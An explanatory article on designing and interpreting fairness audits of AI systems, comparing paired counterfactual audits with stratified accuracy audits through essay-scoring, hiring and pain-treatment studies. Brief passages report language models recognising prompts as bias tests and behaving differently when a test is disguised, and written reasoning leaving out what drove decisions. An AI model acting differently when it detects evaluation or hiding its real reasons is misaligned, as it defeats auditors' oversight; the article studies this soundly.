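# Paired counterfactual audits and stratified accuracy audits of AI systems

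## Two audit designs and the two harms they look for

A fairness audit of an AI system tests whether the system serves different groups of people equally. Schools and employers now use large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to grade and screen people, and researchers mostly check these systems for bias with one of two designs. In a paired audit, also called a correspondence or counterfactual audit, the auditor gives the system two inputs of the same quality that differ only in a sign of group membership, and compares the outputs. In a stratified accuracy audit, also called disaggregated evaluation, the auditor runs the system on inputs with known answers and compares its errors across groups. People report both results as "bias", but they measure different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

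For example, an AI system might score school essays from 1 to 6 in a district with Black and white students. The quality it is supposed to judge is an essay's merit. Nobody can observe merit directly, so auditors use a stand-in, usually the score that trained human raters gave. This stand-in is called the label, and auditors treat it as the correct answer when they count errors.

In a paired audit, the auditor has the system score each of 1,000 essays twice, once with a note that the student is Black and once with a note that the student is white. The note is the group marker, a feature of the input that signals group membership. Names, pronouns and dialects can also be group markers. The essay is the same in both versions, so its quality is too. If the scores average 3.4 with the first note and 3.6 with the second, Black students suffer a judgement penalty of 0.2 points. A judgement penalty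 is a lower score, or in other settings a worse decision, at equal quality. The average difference within the pairs is the paired gap, which the auditor can compute without labels.

In a stratified accuracy audit, the auditor collects unaltered essays written by Black and white students and subtracts each essay's existing human score from the system's score to get a signed error. Suppose the system misses the human score by an average of 0.9 points for Black students and 0.5 for white students, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This is a performance disparity, which means more frequent or larger errors on one group's input, in either direction.

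Either harm can occur without the other. Suppose the system ignores any note about race but misreads essays in non-standard English, and more of the Black students write that way. The two scores in every pair then match, so the paired gap is zero, but the errors on Black students' essays are still larger. Or suppose the system scores every white student's essay 0.1 too high and every Black student's essay 0.1 too low, purely because of the note. The average error size is 0.1 for both groups, so an auditor who compares only error sizes finds no difference, while a paired audit shows a penalty of 0.2.

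Researchers have run both designs on LLMs that assess student writing. Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with descriptions of hypothetical eighth-graders who differed in race, income and type of school. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of LLMs in education, samples whose descriptions mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school received lower scores. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores, which makes the size of the penalty hard to estimate.

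Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, applied the same idea to written comments. They gave four LLMs 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and changed only a sentence about the student's race, sex, learning needs, achievement or motivation. When the prompt described students by race, language or disability, they often got more praise and less substantive criticism. Whether that is a penalty depends on the purpose of feedback. Tan and colleagues consider it harmful because the praise came with assumptions of limited ability and left students with less to work on. When the researchers replaced the explicit statement with a name such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts became smaller and less consistent.

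In a stratified audit, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of school essays with human scores. The Hechinger Report described their June 2024 draft, and FutureEd gives the averages. GPT-4o averaged 2.8 and the human raters 3.7. For Asian American students the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a signed error of about −1.1, compared with about −0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. The larger error for Asian American students is consistent with a judgement penalty, but this design cannot establish one. GPT-4o may have marked down, in any student's essay, some feature that is more common in Asian American students' essays, or the human raters may have scored those essays more generously than they deserved.

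### The résumé experiments

Paired audits of AI descend from experiments on human employers. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the social-science "audit study" to the 1950s. In these field experiments, researchers randomly vary a characteristic of a person and record how others respond, often to detect discrimination that nobody would admit to. The method addresses a problem with ordinary survey data, which is that employers know more about applicants than researchers do. A Black and a white worker who look alike in a survey may therefore look quite different to the person hiring.

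Early labour-market audits sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list three weaknesses in this method: two people never match in everything an employer might notice, the actors knew the purpose of the study and could let it affect their behaviour, and the cost kept samples small. They used written applications instead, as researchers in Britain had since about 1970.

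Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. One stronger and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, carried distinctively Black names such as Jamal Jones, and the other two carried distinctively white names such as Emily Walsh. The researchers chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not link with the expected race. The four résumés differed from one another, but random assignment made the groups comparable, since any given résumé went out sometimes under a Black name and sometimes under a white one.

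Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. The gap was wider for stronger résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% under white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% under Black names, and the second increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who tests only inputs of average quality can therefore misjudge the size of the penalty at other quality levels. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that callbacks don't measure job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the name, and that many Black applicants do not have a distinctive one.

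Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, with up to four pairs per job, each with one Black and one white name. They also randomised sex, age, schooling and work history, so here too the applications in each pair were equivalent on average but not identical. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

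Employers varied widely around that average. The fifth of firms with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but it varied widely between firms, with some favouring men and others women. An average gap near zero across many decision-makers is therefore weak evidence that each of them treats the groups alike.

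With an LLM, the auditor can send the same application twice and change only the name, rather than approximate this with similar applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had fourteen models answer "yes" or "no" to such profiles, with 24,024 Black–white pairs per model. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo advanced white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap as at the 108 firms. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points even after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, although the older generation consists of a single model.

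Unlike the larger study, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied only the applicant's name in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The two results may not conflict, because most of the gaps in the larger study are about one point or less, and Vohra and Ravikiran's 40,726 requests, spread over five models and three fields, may have been too few to detect gaps that small.

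### Errors by group

Stratified accuracy audits come from ordinary machine-learning testing, in which developers run a system on a benchmark, a set of labeled examples, and report how often it is right. A system can have high overall accuracy and still work badly for one group, so researchers began to report accuracy separately for each group. Gender Shades (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a prominent example, found that commercial software classified the gender of lighter-skinned men much more accurately than that of darker-skinned women.

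The procedure is simple to write down. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) takes a labelled dataset, splits it by group, and computes the same performance measure in each part. If the measure is accuracy, Y is the label and Ŷ the system's output, then the accuracy for group a is

accuracy(a) = P(Ŷ = Y | group = a).

The same work distinguishes two kinds of harm that such figures can help identify. A speech recogniser that transcribes one group's speech badly causes a quality-of-service harm, since the product works less well for those users. A hospital system that refers patients to a care programme can cause an allocative harm, since its errors affect who gets a place. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider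 it unreliable to infer unfairness from a difference in performance between groups, as researchers usually do. Their reason is that even the best possible predictor can perform differently on groups whose data differ.

In essay scoring the label is a human score, and a model can err by over- or underrating a group on average or by missing by more for one group than another, regardless of direction. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, measured both kinds of error separately after having GPT-4o score 5,592 PERSUADE essays. In separate sessions they asked GPT-4o to guess from the essay whether the writer was a native speaker of English. Where the guess was right, the average miss was 0.21 larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Where GPT-4o guessed wrongly or gave no answer, the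 difference was small and ran the other way. The essays it classified correctly probably differ from the rest in other respects too, such as fluency, so these results don't establish that recognising a non-native writer causes the extra error.

The two traditions have had little contact in this field. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that research on automated grading has concentrated on accuracy, while research on bias has concentrated on explicit cues such as names. The terminology also blurs the difference between the two designs. Mökander puts *Gender Shades* under the same heading as the résumé experiments, although Buolamwini and Gebru compared photographs of different people and counted errors.

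### Two choices, four combinations

A paired audit and a stratified accuracy audit differ in how they compare inputs and in what they score. An auditor can compare matched pairs or a natural sample of what members of each group actually submit. The auditor can score the judgement itself, such as a grade or a yes, or its correctness against a label. Either way of comparing inputs can be combined with either way of scoring.

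A natural sample with no labels is the cheapest combination. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* found that ChatGPT gave moderately lower scores to Black students than to Asian and Pacific Islander students. The impact ratio, which is used in American employment law, also fits this combination. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so a tool that advances 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants has an impact ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants.

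Such comparisons mix the system's behaviour with differences in what the groups submitted. For average scores the relation is exact:

gap in scores = gap in labels + gap in signed errors.

In the ETS figures, GPT-4o gave Asian American students an average of 3.2, which is 0.4 above its overall average, so a comparison of raw scores would make them look favoured. But the human scores, which serve as the labels, put the same students 0.6 above the human average, so GPT-4o understated their lead by about 0.2.

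The remaining combination, a paired accuracy test, uses both matched inputs and labels. When both versions of an essay share a label, the difference between their signed errors equals the paired gap, because the label cancels out. Labels are still needed to tell which version the system got wrong. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and the system scores the white version half a point higher than the Black version. If the scores are 4 and 3.5, the system underrated the Black student; if they are 4.5 and 4, it overrated the white student.

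Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, include tests of this kind in a toolkit for software that ranks job candidates. They generate résumés with an LLM, some suited to the job and some not, and add one marker at a time. They can then check whether suitable candidates still make the shortlist and unsuitable ones are still left off.

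| | Score the judgement | Score its correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched pairs** | Paired audit. Gao and colleagues: how often a model advances the same profile under Black and white names | Paired accuracy test. Yashwant and colleagues: whether suitable candidates still make the shortlist after a marker is added |
| **Natural sample** | Comparison of raw outputs, including the impact ratio. The Learning Agency: ChatGPT's essay scores by student group | Stratified accuracy audit. Yang and colleagues: GPT-4o's errors against human scores, for native and non-native writers |

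Different cells can give conflicting results on the same inputs. In a trial with 100 base candidates and nine kinds of marker, Yashwant and colleagues found that score changes, shortlist membership and the error rates for suitable and unsuitable candidates all stayed within tolerance. Results were borderline on two other measures: how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was. One of these borderline results came from the neutral résumés, which carried no marker, so it cannot be evidence of unequal treatment.

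## How a paired audit works and what its result means

A paired audit starts with base inputs, such as job applications or patient histories. The auditor makes two versions of each, identical except for the group marker, and has the system judge each version in a separate session. The auditor then tests whether the differences within the pairs lean towards one group. Separate sessions matter because the order of prompts within a conversation can change the scores, as it did in Warr's essay experiment.

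### Building the pairs

The base inputs must require the system to make a judgement. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked LLMs to rate the pain of fictional patients from 0 to 10 and to choose a painkiller. In their pilot, each case included the patient's own rating, and the four models repeated that number exactly in 61% to 100% of their responses. Copied ratings can hardly reveal a gap, because they are the same for every patient. The researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding an injured leg. Inputs with an obvious answer can also hide a gap. In a later set of cases, nine of 17 model configurations chose an opioid for the white male patient at least 95% of the time, so no other patient could get one noticeably more often.

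The swap must change only the marker, which is easy to get wrong. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found that applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white names 3.43. Their schedule had happened to put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the difference almost disappeared. If auditors have an LLM write the two versions, it may also change more than they asked. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used another LLM to screen out edits that changed something besides the intended feature.

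One name per group is not enough, because a name also suggests age, class and region. Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex, and compared every patient with a white man. One model, Google's gemma3, gave all seven other groups slightly higher pain ratings than the white men. Nearly all of that difference came from one white male name, Greg Baker. The other groups averaged 0.133 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.010 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, gemma3 would have seemed biased against white men in its pain ratings, and nobody could have noticed that the result depended on the name. The researchers didn't formally test these small differences, so they may be chance. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used 40 first names per group.

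The auditor should also check that the system associates the marker with the intended group. If a model does not associate a name with a group, a gap of zero doesn't show how it treats that group. The auditor can ask the model, in a separate session, which group the name suggests, although a correct answer doesn't prove that the model makes that association while judging an application. Auditors often skip this step. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from a validated database but did not measure how well their five models recognised them, and Young and Matthews acknowledge the same weakness. Stating a person's race avoids this uncertainty but may prompt a model to answer more carefully. Different markers for the same group can also lead to different conclusions.

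### The paired gap, the flip rate and McNemar's test

Suppose the system answers yes or no to each application. For pair i, let W(i) be 1 if it says yes to the version with a white name and 0 if it says no, and let B(i) be the same for the version with a Black name. With n pairs, the two basic results are

paired gap = the average of W(i) − B(i) over all pairs

flip rate = the share of pairs in which W(i) ≠ B(i).

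Pairs in which both versions get the same answer add nothing to either total. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named version does. Then

paired gap = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n.

Gao and colleagues report both counts for every model in their hiring audit. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and for only the Black name in 443. The paired gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The flip rate is (953 + 443) / 24,024, or 5.8%. In the other 94.2% of pairs, both names got the same answer.

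McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If neither group had an advantage, each flipped pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name. GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 flips should then have split into about 698 each way, give or take 19 or so. The actual split was 255 away from even. The usual form of the test turns this into a single number:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

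If neither group had an advantage, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap.

For ratings, such as essay scores or pain levels, the paired gap is still the average difference, but McNemar's test does not apply, so Young and Matthews used a sign-flip test. A computer randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times, as if the markers had been swapped, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one.

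Both tests assume that the units they count are independent, but pairs built from the same base input are not. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they repeated their analysis with the posting as the unit, and their main conclusions held. The problem is worse with few base inputs. Young and Matthews had only six cases in their first study. Six differences can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, and in two of those patterns every difference points the same way. With the case as the unit, the smallest possible p-value was therefore 2/64, or 0.031, no matter how often they asked the models about the same six patients. That is too large to remain significant after correction for the seven groups they compared.

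### Fourteen models on the same applications

Of the thirteen models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, none favoured white names and seven clearly favoured Black ones. Two more leaned the same way, but too weakly to survive correction for the number of tests, and four showed no detectable gap. The counts for five of the fourteen show how little the flip rate says about the gap:

| Model | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Flip rate | Paired gap in points (95% interval) |
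|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |

A positive gap means the model favoured white names. Gemma-4-31B had the fewest flips of the fourteen models, but it has a clear negative gap because most of those flips favoured Black names. GPT-oss-120b had five times as many flips and has no detectable gap. Ranking the models by flip rate would make GPT-oss-120b look more biased than GPT-3.5-turbo.

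Gao and colleagues also compared men and women, with 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and no other model clearly did. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, although the smallest of those gaps, 0.18 points, was not significant after correction. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points, advancing only the woman in 3,926 pairs and only the man in 1,137. The same model had no significant racial gap, so a good result for one kind of marker doesn't imply a good result for another.

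Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps in the same direction using different materials. They had seven LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reason in writing about 1,336 résumés and decide whom to interview. Each model had at least one gap of 2.7 to 5.1 points in favour of Black or female candidates that its written reasoning mostly left out. These gaps are larger than most of those in the fourteen-model audit. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers stopped some tests as soon as the evidence was strong enough, which tends to exaggerate effects.

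### The noise floor

LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can give two different answers to the same input. Some flips in a paired audit are therefore not caused by the marker. The noise floor is the flip rate when the auditor runs the same input twice.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLMs change their decisions when the patient description stays the same. They had the models manage sixteen fictional cases ten times each, in several steps from triage to prescription. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs of the same case. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The overall rate, or instability floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither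 size nor vendor explained the ranking. If changing a marker in the patient description flips 10% of decisions, that could therefore be good evidence that the marker matters in one model and no evidence in another.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not always make its decisions repeatable, though many auditors assume it does. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, temperature zero removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. But a model they reached through a commercial service still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Such services process requests in groups, and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic, but they also used commercial services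 and did not report a rerun, so it is unclear how many of GPT-oss-120b's flips came from the name.

Their paired gaps are much safer from this problem. Suppose a model says yes to the white-named version of an application with probability p and to the Black-named version with probability q. The two versions can get different answers in two ways:

chance of a yes for the white name only = p(1 − q)

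chance of a yes for the Black name only = q(1 − p).

The flip rate adds these two chances, and the paired gap subtracts them. If the name has no effect, p equals q and the two chances are the same, so they cancel in the gap but add up in the flip rate. In general the subtraction leaves exactly p − q. For the sum, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (p − q)².

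The squared term makes the flip rate a poor detector of small penalties, so a flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence of equal treatment. For example, suppose a model approves a borderline application 55% of the time with a white name and 45% of the time with a Black name. Each version's noise floor is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, and the expected flip rate is 50.5%. The ten-point penalty raises the expected flip rate by only one point, while the expected paired gap is the full ten points.

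Noise still makes the measured gap less precise. It adds nothing to the gap on average, but in any one audit the random flips won't split exactly evenly. The more a model flips, the wider the interval around its gap, which is why the interval in the table is about twice as wide for GPT-oss-120b as for Gemma-4-31B.

The flip rate can reveal effects that cancel out in the paired gap. For example, a model might favour white names for office jobs and Black names for warehouse jobs, leaving an overall gap of zero. If these effects were large enough, the flip rate would exceed the noise floor. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports both the flip rate and the noise floor for models that assess the work of call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet had a flip rate of 5.41% and a floor of 1.33%, so most of its flips probably came from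 the altered details. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its flips could be noise. Comparing the flip rate with the floor does not show which group was disadvantaged.

Nghiem and colleagues tested a two-step hiring process in which four LLMs wrote nearly a million short summaries of résumés and another LLM made simulated hiring decisions from them. The wording varied slightly more between summaries of the same résumé under different names than between repeated runs under the same name. The facts stayed largely stable, and most of the variation was in the sentence that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. Some hiring decisions changed with the name, but no group had a consistent advantage. These effects mostly cancelled, so the paired gap was close to zero even though an applicant could lose an interview because of a name.

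### An audit of pain treatment

Studies of human clinicians have repeatedly found that they undertreat pain in patients from racial minorities. Young and Matthews tested whether LLMs do the same. In their first study, four models assessed six patients, each presented as a man and as a woman of each of four races. When the prompt stated race and sex, gemma3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 5.7% of pairs. Yet its noise floor, the rate at which its decision changed when nothing about the patient did, was higher, at 17.9%.

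The random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, explains this. The researchers used the same seed for both versions in a pair, which removed much of the noise, but used different seeds to measure the floor. When they used different seeds for the pairs as well, the flip rate rose to 19.3%, slightly above the floor. The other three models showed the same pattern or a weaker one. Measuring the two rates under different conditions can therefore inflate the floor and hide a real effect.

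In the first study, pain ratings and opioid decisions for the other groups did not differ significantly from those for the white man after correction. The second study added 50 cases written by a clinical expert and extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a more lenient correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. In four of them, the model rated a Black patient's pain about 0.15 points higher than the white man's, and in two it offered an opioid about ten percentage points more often. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to take special care when a prompt names a protected group, but they did not test this.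 They wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, so the findings are exploratory.

### Question format and test recognition

Paired audits of LLMs have found bias in opposite directions. Vohra and Ravikiran note that some audits, such as a hiring study by Gaebler and co-authors, found favouritism towards women and minorities, while others found penalties for minority applicants. The way auditors put the question may partly explain this. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. The differences were also several times larger when Lukk disguised the test.

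Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of twelve applications per field, and had five models rate each application from 1 to 5, answer yes or no, or rank four applications. In the ranking test, each set of four mixed applications of different quality, so no single prompt looked like an audit. The researchers could still estimate the effect of race because they rotated the names so that, over many sets, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

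Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, about half the advantage Lukk found. The 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so a small advantage for Black names remains quite possible. The yes-or-no gap was 0.2 points in favour of white names, and the ranking gap was also close to zero. When they reran Lukk's aid requests on their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may depend on something in those requests. It may also depend on forcing models to choose, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings.

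When the four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Shown their own prompt in a new session and asked what it was for, the models described the name sets as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and the hobby and neighbourhood sets just as often. The models may have tied the applications because they could tell they were being tested, or only because the content was identical. Either way, ranking otherwise identical applications side by side gives the auditor no information about the models' preferences.

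The measured rate of test recognition also depends on how the question is asked. When a multiple-choice question listed a fairness test among the options, the models picked it for 70% of the disguised sets and for 74% of similar sets in which all four names came from the same group. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified a fairness test for only 2% of the disguised sets and for none of the applications shown on their own. These results suggest that one-at-a-time audits are much less conspicuous than side-by-side comparisons of identical texts, although a model's answer about a prompt does not directly measure what influenced its earlier judgement.

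When a system ranks applications, the order in which they are listed can also affect the result. Applications at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the same rankings, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the position effect is larger. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

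### What a null result supports

A paired audit that finds no significant gap supports a limited claim: for these inputs, markers, instructions and settings, the average gap is probably no larger than the interval around it allows. How much that is worth depends first on the number of pairs. Young and Matthews calculate the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting. For yes-or-no decisions with a small gap, their formula comes to roughly

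smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(flip rate / n).

At a flip rate of 6%, an audit with 1,000 independent pairs can detect a gap of about 2.2 points, and one with 24,024 pairs can detect a gap of about 0.4 points. The smaller audit would have had just under an 80% chance of detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names.

An auditor can turn a null result into positive evidence by deciding in advance how large a gap would matter and showing that the whole interval lies below that size. GPT-5.4-mini passes this test for a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, since its interval runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 in favour of white ones. In the pain audit, every difference in ratings was reliably smaller than one point on the ten-point scale, and on the expert's 50 cases all but one of 238 differences were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. The opioid results were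 much less certain. The first study's six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so that null result is weak evidence about whether the models would deny some patients strong painkillers. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had reported in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

Auditors can also plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether their analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, they estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Because they altered the rankings rather than the applications, this tests the statistical analysis, not whether the models detected the names.

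A null result applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. Young and Matthews ran two copies of the same Gemma 3 model, a compressed copy on their own machine and a higher-precision copy through a commercial service. The commercial copy recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. They found no change in the differences between patient groups, but copies whose treatment recommendations differ this much need separate audits.

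## How a stratified accuracy audit works and what its result means

A stratified accuracy audit needs a natural sample of inputs, with a label for each input and the group of the person behind it. The auditor computes the same measure of error for every group and an interval for each difference between groups. Debelak and Ziegler (2026) describe this check for essay scorers in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*. They expect a fair scorer to have similar accuracy in every group and an average signed error close to zero, though a scorer can meet either condition without meeting the other.

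### The sample, the labels and the groups

The sample should resemble the inputs the system will handle in use, because its errors may differ on other material. Small groups often make the results imprecise. Of the 5,592 PERSUADE essays that Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score, only 561 came from non-native speakers of English, and 374 of those were about one topic, distance learning. Another topic had only 26. If signed errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an average over 26 essays is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, so a real gap of 0.2 points could easily go unnoticed. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by collecting extra essays from small groups.

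Human raters label essays, and they disagree with one another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement between models and raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on the most common index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They note that low agreement can come from poor human ratings as well as from a poor model.

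If raters randomly score some essays a point too high and others a point too low, their mistakes roughly cancel in the scorer's average signed error but make the average size of its errors look larger. An audit could therefore find a performance disparity only because the raters were less consistent on one group's essays. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language tests, found no bias by gender, task or language of use in its main sample. It found small biases by task and language among the essays on which human raters agreed only weakly, so these biases may reflect the raters as much as the models. If raters instead consistently mark one group down, a scorer that copies them will appear to make no errors.

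The auditor also needs to know each writer's group. The Learning Agency collected about 24,000 school essays for its ASAP 2.0 dataset, along with each student's race, gender, economic disadvantage and English learner status. Without such records, the auditor has to guess, and wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a real gap look smaller.

### Five measures of error

Suppose a school passes every essay that the system scores 4 or higher, and the label shows which essays deserved to pass. The auditor can compare groups on any of these measures:

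| Measure | What the auditor computes for each group | What a gap between groups can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all essays that the system gets right | The system works less well for one group |
| False positive rate | Share of essays deserving a fail that the system passes | One group more often gets a pass it did not earn |
| False negative rate | Share of essays deserving a pass that the system fails | One group more often loses a pass it earned |
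| Calibration | Average label among essays that received the same system score | The same score stands for different quality |
| Mean signed error | Average of the system's score minus the label | The system overrates or underrates one group |

Comparing accuracy across groups measures performance disparities. The other four measures can suggest a judgement penalty but can't establish one, because the essays differ in more than the writer's group.

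Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what the system is meant to detect. When an essay scorer decides who passes, a false negative fails a student who should have passed. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes the equal opportunity criterion, under which students who deserve a high score are equally likely to get one whatever their group, so false negative rates must be equal across groups.

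The harmful error in software that detects AI-written text is the false positive, because it leads to an honest student being accused of cheating. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports on six experiments with such detectors. The median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native speakers of English and 3.2% for native speakers. An accuracy figure would have combined these false positives with the detectors' results on text that an AI wrote.

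Calibration matters most to people who act on the score. For example, among essays that the system scored 4, the human scores might average 4.0 for white students and 4.3 for Black students. A teacher who treated every 4 alike would underrate the Black students. When a larger share of one group deserves to pass, a system often cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups.

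### Equal accuracy with a hidden penalty

Suppose an essay scorer is right on 80 of 100 essays in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, ten of the 20 errors are one point too high and ten are one point too low. In group B, all 20 are one point too low. In a third group, C, the scorer is usually wrong, but it scores essays too high as often as too low.

| Group | Right | One point too high | One point too low | Accuracy | Average miss | Mean signed error |
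|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |

An auditor who compared only accuracy, or only the average size of the errors, would find no difference between A and B, even though students in group B lose 0.2 points on average. If ten of their underrated essays deserved exactly a 4, ten students who should have passed would fail. An auditor who compared only mean signed errors would wrongly conclude that the scorer serves A and C equally well.

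Real scorers can also have large errors that cancel out. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored the ASAP 2.0 essays from 1 to 6. With the full scoring guide in the prompt, its mean signed error was only −0.05, but its scores were an average of 0.60 points away from the human scores.

Essay-scoring researchers often report group differences as R², the share of the variation in errors that a regression estimates is associated with group membership. Overall score accuracy is the R² for squared errors, which don't show whether a score was too high or too low. Overall score difference is the R² for signed errors, and conditional score difference also takes the human score into account. For groups A and B, R² is 0 for the squared errors and about 0.05 for the signed errors.

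Here, the whole 0.2-point penalty produces an R² of only 0.05, even though it is almost half a standard deviation of the errors. R² also has no sign, so it cannot show on its own which group the system underrated.

### Intervals and sample size

With 100 essays in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between A and B runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points. The interval for the difference in mean signed error runs from about −0.32 to −0.08. The sample is therefore large enough to detect group B's penalty, but too small to establish that accuracy is equal in the two groups.

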